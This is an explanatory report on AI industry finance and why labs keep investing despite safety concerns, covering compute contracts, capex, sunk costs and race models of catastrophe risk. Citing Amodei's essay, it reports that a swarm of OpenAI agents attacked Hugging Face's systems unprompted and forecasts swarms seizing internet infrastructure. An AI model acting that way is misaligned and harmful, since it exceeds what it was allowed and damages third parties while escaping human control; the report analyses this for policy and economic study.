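# Why AI companies keep investing despite safety concerns, and what a slowdown would do to share prices

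## Who is paying for AI, and what would count as a slowdown?

The artificial intelligence (AI) industry is a chain of companies that buy from one another. Developers of AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude are at one end, and suppliers of the chips, buildings and electricity that the models need are at the other. The industry spent a record amount on new equipment in 2026. That September, some of its leaders called for slower progress because they thought the technology was advancing faster than the means of keeping it safe. This report examines why the companies keep investing and what would happen to share prices if they slowed down.

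Four kinds of company matter here. A frontier lab develops the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A hyperscaler is a very large cloud or platform company that builds data centres (warehouses full of computers) on a massive scale. Hyperscalers include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet. A neocloud, such as CoreWeave, is a smaller and often heavily indebted company that rents out AI computing power. Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, sell the specialised processors (GPUs) that do the calculations.

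### Following a dollar through the industry

Businesses and individuals pay AI companies to use their products. A software firm that uses Claude to write code pays Anthropic based on usage, and a person who wants more than the free version of ChatGPT pays OpenAI a monthly subscription. Businesses bring in much of the money. More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*). OpenAI also sells advertising and cybersecurity products.

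The lab then pays a large part of that dollar to the owners of the computers it uses. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. It spent $5.0 billion of that, or about 30 cents of every dollar, on computing power under short-term contracts, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), which cites the company's filing for its stock-market listing. That excludes the cheaper computing power it buys under multi-year contracts. Anthropic ended the quarter with an operating loss, meaning its ordinary business cost more to run than it brought in. It was due to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure over the following 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

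Most of this money goes to hyperscalers. Anthropic rents from Google's cloud business and has committed to use up to five gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. OpenAI relies partly on Oracle. Oracle told analysts that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Oracle's data centre in Abilene, Texas, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*.

The hyperscalers in turn pay chipmakers, construction firms and power suppliers. Google said that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on data centres.

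Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so part of what they invest comes back to them as cloud revenue. Ehsan points out that this makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment. Alphabet is also both a lab and a hyperscaler, as is Meta, which launched its first frontier model in 2026. The same dollar can count as revenue at a lab, then at a cloud company, then at Nvidia, so adding their revenues together would overstate the size of the industry.

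### What the labs earn and what the builders spend

AI companies often state their sales as a run rate, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. The company multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12, so a single strong month raises the figure a lot. Ehsan's more cautious estimate, four times the third quarter's revenue, is about $68 billion.

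OpenAI's run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. That was no higher than two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the number, so the two labs' figures are not strictly comparable. Together they come to about $130 billion a year.

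The builders spend larger sums. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips, data centres and power supply. In September 2026 BofA Global Research expected the five hyperscalers to spend about $795 billion in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026). The companies have since reported their third-quarter results, and the table shows their own plans, taken from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) for the first four companies and Holloway's *Oracle Q1 Results* (2026) for Oracle.

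| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Latest plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Oracle | – | $90–95 billion (year to May 2027) |

The figures for the first four companies add up to $720–740 billion. Adding Oracle brings the total to $810–835 billion, a little above BofA's estimate, though the periods do not match exactly because Oracle's financial year starts in June and Microsoft's in July. In the third quarter, the first four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

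Figures for 2027 are less certain because they rest on analysts' forecasts and general statements from the companies. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Google expects a significant increase. By early November the average forecast for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft combined was $1.04 trillion, according to the investment bank Jefferies, as reported in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). If Oracle spent half of what it plans for its current year, the five companies' total would slightly exceed BofA's September number. Jefferies columnist Christopher Wood doubts the forecasts and thinks the spending race may peak in 2026, or at least pause. The research firm TrendForce counts more companies, including four Chinese ones, and puts the total at $957 billion for 2026 and over $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to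 exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

The two leading independent labs sell about $130 billion of AI a year, and the hyperscalers spend more than $800 billion. This comparison overstates the gap. Hyperscalers have many other customers, and Amazon's cloud business alone had revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter. Capex also buys assets that last for years. Google expects its servers to be useful for about six years and its data centres for seven to 40, so $100 of its infrastructure spending adds roughly $12 to $16 a year to its costs.

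Customers pay for only part of today's AI. Shareholders and lenders pay for much of the rest because they expect far more customers later. The hyperscalers draw on the profits of older businesses such as advertising, online retail and office software, but these profits no longer always cover their spending. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than their operations generated. Meta (2026) reported that its revenue grew by 26% from a year earlier while its costs grew by 68%. Lenders cover a growing part of the shortfall. The labs depend on investors. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to a report that Forlini cites. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) notes that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November.

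A share is a small piece of ownership in a company, and its price reflects what investors think the company's future profits are worth today. They value a dollar of distant profit at less than a dollar now, because it comes later and may not come at all. A share's price can therefore fall while profits are rising, if investors begin to expect later profits to be smaller or slower to arrive than they had thought.

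### The people who warn also direct the spending

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists the safety concerns as the loss of human control over AI systems, the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Two recent developments had persuaded him that progress must slow. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one well-placed person's forecast, and the Hugging Face attack did little economic harm.

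In economics, an externality is a cost that falls partly on people other than the company that causes it. If a lab's agents hijacked computers around the world, the computers' owners would bear most of the cost, even though they had never dealt with the lab, and the lab would pay only what courts or governments made it pay. A company that considers only its own profit will therefore accept more risk than it would if it had to bear the whole cost.

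Amodei runs one of the AI companies, which makes this case odder than one in which companies simply impose risks on others for profit. He and Anthropic's six other co-founders also have an unusual degree of control over it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives them 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them on those, although a separate trust chooses the majority of the board. Yet Anthropic keeps buying computing power as fast as it can get it, paying a premium when it has to. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds a sharper tension in the filing. He reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as having AI improve AI, which is the development that Amodei puts first among his reasons for slowing down.

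The labs are the clearest case of companies investing in AI despite safety concerns. Executives at the hyperscalers talk differently, at least to investors. Fitzgerald counts how often each hyperscaler mentions superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, when it presents its results. In October the count was zero for both Amazon and Google. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke instead of a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. Executives are unlikely to share private worries on an earnings call, so the count is weak evidence of what they believe. But hyperscalers order most of the data centres, so a change of heart at a lab would affect most of the industry's capex only indirectly, through how much computing power the lab orders.

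### Three things that "slowing down" can mean

A slowdown here means a deliberate reduction in pace. The term covers at least three decisions: releasing models later, training stronger models more slowly, and building fewer data centres. People who argue about the economics of a slowdown often have different decisions in mind.

The mildest kind of slowdown is a delayed release. A lab finishes a model, then holds it back for some weeks or months while its own staff or outside evaluators test it. The lab loses the new model's sales during that time and may lose some customers to a rival. It still needs nearly all its computers, because it keeps serving customers with its existing models and the testing also takes computing power.

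A deeper kind of slowdown would be to slow training itself. A lab trains a model by running enormous numbers of calculations over data, then runs the finished model each time a customer asks it something. Both stages use the same sort of chips. A lab could train less often, use less computing power for each new model, or wait between one generation and the next. Amodei proposes a moderate version of this. He says that pacing means taking enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

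In a market that is growing quickly, slower training may only delay some orders for new chips rather than leave data centres empty. If a lab uses 40 of every 100 chips for training and 60 for serving customers (the numbers are invented), halving its training frees 20 chips. Once customers' use has grown by a third, those 20 are busy again, and any further growth requires new chips.

Conditions in 2026 mostly fit that picture. Anthropic paid extra for computing power at short notice because it could not get enough of the cheaper kind. Oracle, which has a clear incentive to advertise strong demand, said that 97.9% of its GPUs were in use and that customers had renewed or taken over every expiring GPU contract at prices 20% higher. According to 龙, most of those chips were at least four years old. Labs train their strongest models on newer hardware, so customers almost certainly wanted the old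 chips for other work. But use may not always grow. OpenAI's sales were flat for two months, so it would have had more trouble finding work for 20 spare chips than Anthropic, whose revenue rose by 47% from the second quarter to the third.

Suppliers are affected most directly when a hyperscaler or neocloud builds fewer data centres, because cancelling or postponing construction also cancels or postpones orders for chips, cooling equipment and power. After the September calls for a slowdown, Chuck Carlson, who heads Horizon Investment Services, told Reuters that the trouble would begin with cancelled orders and construction deals, and that so far there was only talk. Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth told Reuters he expected the building to continue whatever the chief executives said about guardrails, and thought a credible safety framework might even make long-term investment easier to justify.

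Construction can also fall behind while the labs keep working at full speed. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, for reasons unrelated to safety.

So later releases and slower training need not reduce data-centre construction, but over several years they could. Hyperscalers are ordering data centres for 2028 and beyond on the assumption that AI will by then do work it cannot do today. If better models arrived much later than planned, so would some of the expected customers, and hyperscalers that foresaw this would trim their orders in advance. Kratz made a similar point about chipmakers, whose shares he considered the most vulnerable to slower improvement in AI capabilities. How much construction would continue during a slowdown in training depends on how long the slowdown lasts and how much unmet demand there is for existing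 models.

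## Does money already committed force companies to carry on?

Money that a company has already spent and cannot recover is a sunk cost. The standard rule in economics textbooks is to ignore sunk costs, because a decision can only change the future. A company should instead compare what each option will bring in with what it will cost from now on. By that rule, the money already spent on data centres is not a reason to build more. But AI companies have also promised to pay large sums in the coming years, and those promises can bind them in ways that past spending cannot.

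### What the rule says about running, building and training

Suppose a company has spent $50 billion on a data centre (the numbers are invented). Each year the data centre brings in $6 billion and costs $4 billion to run. Keeping it open earns $2 billion a year and closing it earns nothing, so the company should keep it open. That would still be true if the data centre had cost ten times as much to build.

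Suppose a company has spent $30 billion of the $50 billion needed to build a data centre, then learns that the finished centre will only ever earn $25 billion above its running costs. It should still finish the job, because it would spend another $20 billion and earn $25 billion. The earlier spending matters only because it reduced the amount left to spend. It doesn't justify building a second data centre, which would cost the full $50 billion and earn half of that.

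The same reasoning applies to models. A lab should keep selling a finished model as long as customers pay more than it costs to serve them. Whether to train a stronger one depends on what the new model would cost, what it would earn and how dangerous it might be. An executive who argues that the lab must train the next model because the last one cost so much is making a mistake. A better argument is that the lab has signed contracts it can pay for only if sales grow.

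### Bills that fall due whether or not anyone uses the chips

Cloud companies order chips and buildings years ahead, so they ask labs to commit years ahead too. Many of the contracts set a minimum amount of computing power that the lab must pay for even if it uses less.

Anthropic had to disclose the terms of its cloud contracts before selling shares. It owes Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by June 2033, as Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It can leave a contract if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach, and it can drop any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft has not delivered. Neither term lets it leave because it has decided to train more slowly.

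Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments total $900.9 billion, and some run until 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. That leaves an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, which the company's sales would not cover if they stayed at their current annual run rate of about $81 billion.

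Anthropic may be able to get out of some of these commitments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) explains that, in a slightly earlier version of the filing, $213.8 billion came with a right to terminate or an unmet condition, such as a supplier still having to find financing. If all of that fell due before 2031 and Anthropic could drop it, the average bill would fall to about $53 billion a year, which current sales could cover. The true figure is somewhere between that and the average with every commitment included, and the lower it is, the better Anthropic could cope with slow growth.

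Anthropic has much less flexibility in the coming year, when only about $4.3 billion of what it owes is of this softer kind. But it had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $81 billion in November, so it holds about three times what it owes for the year. Releasing a model a few months late would not put those payments at risk, though several years of weak growth could.

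Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its commitments around a scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning one worse than about nine in ten possible outcomes. That would leave a good deal of room for a slowdown. But he said this before Anthropic signed its largest contracts with Google and Amazon in the spring of 2026, so it is not clear that its total commitments still fit such a scenario.

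Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic itself has. About 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic tells investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations.

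Some contracts are easier to leave. Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Leaving would therefore cost Anthropic about three months' rent. Labs that want to keep the option of slowing down could ask for more contracts like this, though suppliers would probably charge for taking on the risk.

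OpenAI has published no such filing, so its position is harder to judge. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing contracts at $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The total equals nearly 15 years of OpenAI's sales at the current rate. On the same count, which excludes data-centre leases, Anthropic's contracts equal about eight years of its sales. Both ratios may be too high because the totals include some contracts at their upper limits. Public documents do not show whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its contracts.

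Minimum payments also change the cost of training a model. If a lab owes the same amount however it uses the chips, another training run adds almost nothing to its computing bill. The main cost is the sales it gives up by not using those chips to serve customers, which is high when customers are waiting for capacity and close to zero when the chips would otherwise be idle. So a lab with disappointing sales has a financial reason to train more, at least until its cash runs short.

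A company that cut back on research might hope to fill the spare chips with paying customers. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, according to Kahn. Halving its research computing would have freed about twice as much computing power as all its customers were using, so their use would have had to triple to take up the freed capacity. At the third quarter's pace, revenue would triple in about nine months, but it would probably grow more slowly if new models were delayed.

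### When growth slows and debt payments do not

A company with one data centre might have revenue of 12, running costs of 4 and debt payments of 7, leaving it with 1. If growth slows and revenue is only 10, the company is short by 1. The data centre still earns 6 more than it costs to run, and closing it would leave the company short by 7. So the company will keep it open and try to cover the missing 1 from savings, shareholders or new lenders.

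If nobody provides the money, the company defaults and its lenders take over the data centre or sell it. The new owner has the same reason to keep it running. Debt is therefore a much greater risk to the company's owners than to the data centre's operation, and executives who answer to those owners will want revenue to reach 12.

Debt can also make shareholders reckless, a problem Michael Jensen and William Meckling described in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Suppose a company owes 7 and can choose between a plan that is certain to earn 6 and a gamble that earns either 10 or nothing, with equal chances. The gamble earns only 5 on average, but it gives shareholders 3 half of the time, while the safe plan leaves them with nothing. Rushing out a powerful model could be a gamble of this kind. Lenders write loan terms to limit this danger, and there is no good evidence that an AI company has yet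 taken a safety risk for this reason.

CoreWeave comes closest to the company in the example. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $3.66 billion and paid $846 million in net interest, or 23 cents of every dollar of revenue (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*, 2026). It planned capex of $37–39 billion for the year, nearly three times its expected revenue. Customers have signed up for another $132.5 billion of its services, which protects CoreWeave from a short slowdown as long as those customers can pay. The company has ruled out new unsecured borrowing (loans with nothing pledged against them) for now, and one analyst called it "a structurally challenged business" (Dina, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, 2026).

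CoreWeave has secured much of its borrowing on chips. In 2023 it borrowed $2.3 billion from a group led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone, with Nvidia chips as collateral. In a typical loan of this sort, a separate subsidiary owns the chips and holds the customer's contract. The customer's payments cover the running costs first, then the interest and repayments, and CoreWeave gets what remains. If the customer stops paying, the lender can seize the chips.

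Chips lose value quickly, so lenders want most of their money back within a few years. Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI technology was moving so fast. A $30,000 chip that is worthless after five years loses an average of $500 a month, even if it sits unused. Its owner therefore has good reason to use it at once, but can do so just as well by serving existing customers as by training new models.

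A slowdown might help old chips keep their value for longer. They lose value mainly because better ones replace them, and labs that trained more slowly would have less need for the newest chips. In 2026, Oracle's customers were already renewing contracts for chips at least four years old at higher prices, but that was during a shortage. A fall in demand could lower prices instead.

Data-centre leases last longer than chips. At the end of August 2026 Oracle had committed to $288 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). The company said in a December 2025 filing that such leases, almost all for data centres and cloud capacity, would run for 15 to 19 years. Its contract with OpenAI lasts about five years, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025. If OpenAI did not renew, Oracle would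 have to find other customers for the buildings, on which it would owe rent for another decade or more.

Oracle also had about $156 billion of debt, up from $105 billion a year earlier (Scott, 2026, *Oracle's (NYSE: ORCL) $156 Billion Debt Load*). In the quarter to August, its capex was $5.4 billion more than its operations brought in, even with $11.4 billion of advance payments from customers included. In October it told investors that it would cap new borrowing at $20 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*). A month later it said that share and bond sales, together with financing from its suppliers, had fully funded its work for OpenAI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*). So Oracle can pay to build the data centres, but it still depends on OpenAI, whose sales were flat that autumn, to pay for using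 them.

### Suppliers that invest in their own customers

Some of the money Amazon and Alphabet invest in AI labs comes back to them as revenue, because the labs are also their customers. People call this circular financing. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on renting computing power from that company, the company reports $10 billion of sales and owns part of the lab, although no outside customer has yet paid for anything.

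Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to invest up to $25 billion more, most of it tied to milestones, and Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to InterCapital's *meet the father of claude*. Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power, as Cape Fear Advisors note in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In a similar but smaller deal, the chipmaker AMD will buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and supply computing capacity expected to be worth more than $20 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

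Even if Amazon invests the full $33 billion in Anthropic, that would cover only 30% of the minimum Anthropic owes Amazon. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

Circular financing gives the supplier more reason to dislike a slowdown, because it would sell less computing power and its stake in the lab might also lose value. But the arrangement could also make the supplier more flexible about payment. Amazon would gain little by forcing Anthropic into bankruptcy over a missed payment, so it might well give Anthropic longer to pay. This would be easiest if only one lab slowed down while demand stayed strong, because Amazon could rent the unused chips to someone else. If all the labs slowed down at once, there might be few other customers.

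The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, and says stress in one area is becoming more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bond borrowing by financially sound companies.

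The Bank also estimates that the debts and other commitments of six hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) exceed $4 trillion. Faisal (2026) points out in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that this is not a forecast of losses. The total includes ordinary debt, leases, promised purchases and guarantees. Many of these commitments belong to separate companies that hyperscalers set up or support, so outsiders can't easily see who would have to pay if a project failed.

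The Bank says these commitments could come under strain if people began to expect less revenue from AI. A long safety slowdown could have that effect, though the Bank does not single it out. The Bank found that the swings in AI shares during the autumn had spread little to other markets.

### Do executives throw good money after bad?

People often let money they have already spent influence whether they spend more, even though the sunk-cost rule says to ignore it. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, a 1985 study by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, students imagined running an airline company that could spend $1 million to finish developing a plane that radar could not detect. A rival had just begun selling a better one. When the company had already spent $9 million on the project, 41 of 48 students chose to finish it. When the question mentioned no earlier spending, only 10 of 60 chose to spend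 the $1 million.

Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for the tendency to put more into a failing course of action. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Barry Staw, 1976) tested one cause. Business students picked one of two divisions of an imaginary company to receive extra research money, learned how their choice had turned out, then divided a further $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave the division they had picked about $13 million of the new money. Students who took over after someone else's bad choice gave that division about $9 million. People seem to spend more partly to show that their original decision was right.

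These were students with imaginary money, whereas a company's board has accountants, lenders and outside directors to challenge it. But some evidence comes from real companies. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks recognised more losses on bad loans after senior managers left. That fits escalation, since the new managers had no need to defend the loans, but a bank may also replace its managers because it has already decided to clean up its books.

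The leading labs have the conditions for this bias, since several of the people who chose to expand are still in charge. But the research covers failing projects, and Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in a single quarter, so the bias is not needed to explain why Anthropic keeps investing. OpenAI's flat sales would be a better test if they last. Oracle and CoreWeave both limited some of their borrowing that autumn, which is the opposite of escalation, though their lenders may have left them little choice.

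Carrying on can also be sensible even when it looks like bias. R. Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that a company may carry on to protect its reputation for finishing what it starts, or because past spending has left it too little money to try anything else. A lab that abandoned a data centre halfway might find it harder to get good terms on the next one. Escalation of commitment therefore plausibly adds to the pressure to keep investing, but there is little evidence that it explains much of the spending on AI.

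### The companies that could stop

The argument that existing commitments force companies to carry on is weakest for the companies that spend the most. According to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses generate, while neoclouds have to use other people's money. This slightly overstates the large companies' position, because Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter, but they could close the gap by building less. A company that brings in 100 from its operations and spends 110 on capex would have 45 left over if it halved its capex. CoreWeave would still owe $846 million in interest each quarter if it stopped building.

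Even the richest companies could not stop investing immediately. Sean puts Amazon's leases that have not yet started at $165 billion and its undelivered cloud orders at about $578 billion. Anthropic's minimum commitment accounts for 19% of those orders. If Amazon stopped building, it would have trouble supplying what it has sold.

Existing commitments do not force a hyperscaler to start new projects. It can choose not to sign another lease or order more chips, and since servers last only about five or six years, its fleet will shrink if it does not replace them. Within a few years it could be spending far less without breaking a contract. Existing commitments can explain why Amazon finishes the data centres it has promised to Anthropic, but not why it plans to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

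## Why would a company that fears the risk not slow down by itself?

A company that could afford to slow down may carry on because it expects its rivals to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and asks why companies that would all rather slow down find it hard to do so together.

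Economists study this kind of problem by looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no company could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for every company in it. In the economic models below, slowing down means developing stronger AI models more slowly.

### From patent races to AI races

Economists began to model patent races in the late 1970s. Suppose two companies each have a 50% chance of winning a patent worth $100 million (the numbers are invented). By spending an extra $20 million, either company can raise its chance to 75%, a gain worth $25 million. If both spend the money, their chances return to 50% and each is $20 million worse off. Neither can safely stop on its own, because its chance would then fall to 25%.

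In later models, where companies can watch each other's progress, a close rival may leapfrog the leader, and a company may give up once it has fallen far enough behind. A patent race at least brings the public the invention sooner, but an AI race may also raise the chance of a catastrophe that harms everyone, including the companies themselves.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds this danger in a simple way. Each team has some skill at building AI and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, from 0 (it does not care who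 wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose there are n teams, and none knows its own skill or anyone else's. Each team's skill is equally likely to be anything between 0 and μ. A team that lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

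In a model of an AI race, suppose two teams each consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster (enmity, e = 1), and capability matters as much as skimping on safety in deciding who wins (μ = 1). Each team then chooses a safety level of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they both choose complete safety.

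This race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their skill levels. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if each team learns its own skill, because weak teams then cut corners on safety to compensate. It is also about 67% if everyone's skill is public, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so a team cannot slow down and see whether the others follow.

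### What a lab gains by arriving a month sooner

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three labs. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers (45% in the starting case), research to make stronger models (50%) and safety research (5%). The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab slows down by moving computing power from research on stronger models to serving customers.

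If no catastrophe occurs in this period, each of the three labs keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win the prize, but a late lab still has a chance because customers can switch. A catastrophe at any one lab leaves all three with nothing.

Delay reduces the danger by giving safety researchers more time to learn, but existing AI also has longer to cause harm. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from a one-month delay the value of a month, V. If safety research taught nobody anything, V would be negative, meaning that delay would increase the danger.

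Gan measures V in cumulative hazard, not percentage points of probability. In the starting case, the chance of catastrophe is 75% and V is about 8.3% a month. If all three labs took one month longer, that chance would fall to about 73%.

Suppose the three labs are level and one of them considers arriving a month sooner. Getting its money earlier is worth 0.25% of its expected value. A month's lead also raises its chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to about 35.0%, which is worth another 2.5%. Its total gain is 2.75%. If all three labs sped up by a month, the hazard would rise by V, but this lab is only one of three sources of danger, so its own haste adds a third of V. It therefore gains from speeding up as long as V is below three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Gan calls this the racing hurdle, and the general formula is:

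racing hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1) × Π/(Π + NB)

- N is the number of labs, here 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the amount by which a dollar loses value when it comes a month later, here 0.0025.
- κ (kappa) measures how much an early arrival helps a lab win the prize, here 0.075. Each month's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, or about 1.08.
- Π is the value of the prize, here three times B.
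- B is the value of the business that each surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins.

The first term is 3 × 0.0025 = 0.0075. In the second term, Π/(Π + NB) is 3B/(3B + 3B), or one half, so the term is 0.075 × 2 × ½ = 0.075. The sum is 0.0825, or about 8.3% a month.

Labs would accept a delay more readily under a common rule, which here means one research share that binds every lab. If all three labs arrive a month later, one of them still wins the prize and nobody's odds change. They lose only the 0.25% that comes from waiting, so together they would accept the month's delay if it reduced the hazard by more than that. A lab racing the others would need a reduction 33 times as large to accept the same delay.

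### What happens if one lab slows down alone

The table compares the race with two kinds of slowdown. Most of its figures are Gan's. The arrival times in the two rows where one lab slows alone, and all of the last column, come from putting Gan's numbers into the model's formulas, with B set at 100.

| Scenario | Computing power for stronger models | Months to the end of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value of the lab that slows |
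| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% | 48 |
| One lab cuts to 10% | 10% (rivals 46%) | 28 (rivals 18) | 68% | 47 |
| One lab almost stops | 0.06% (rivals 35%) | 69 (rivals 20) | 57% | 38 |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% | about 100 |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% | about 160 |

A lab that almost stops by itself loses about a fifth of its value. It makes a catastrophe much less likely, but its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in 80. It also reduces the risk only 27% as much as the same limit would if it bound all three labs. Under the unlimited common rule, each lab would be worth more than three times as much as in the race, because it would probably survive to enjoy its profits.

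A milder unilateral slowdown costs the lab almost nothing, though it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only seven percentage points. So even in this model, fear of rivals is a much better reason to refuse to stop than to refuse to slow down at all. The model assumes that a lab cares only about its own value. Executives who also cared about everyone else's losses would accept a larger sacrifice.

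In the model, a voluntary promise to follow the common rule would not hold, because each lab could gain by breaking it. Rules that cover only safety work, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, leave the racing hurdle in place. If every lab gave 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing labs would put all the rest into stronger models and leave none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%, or to 4.1% if a common rule on speed also applied.

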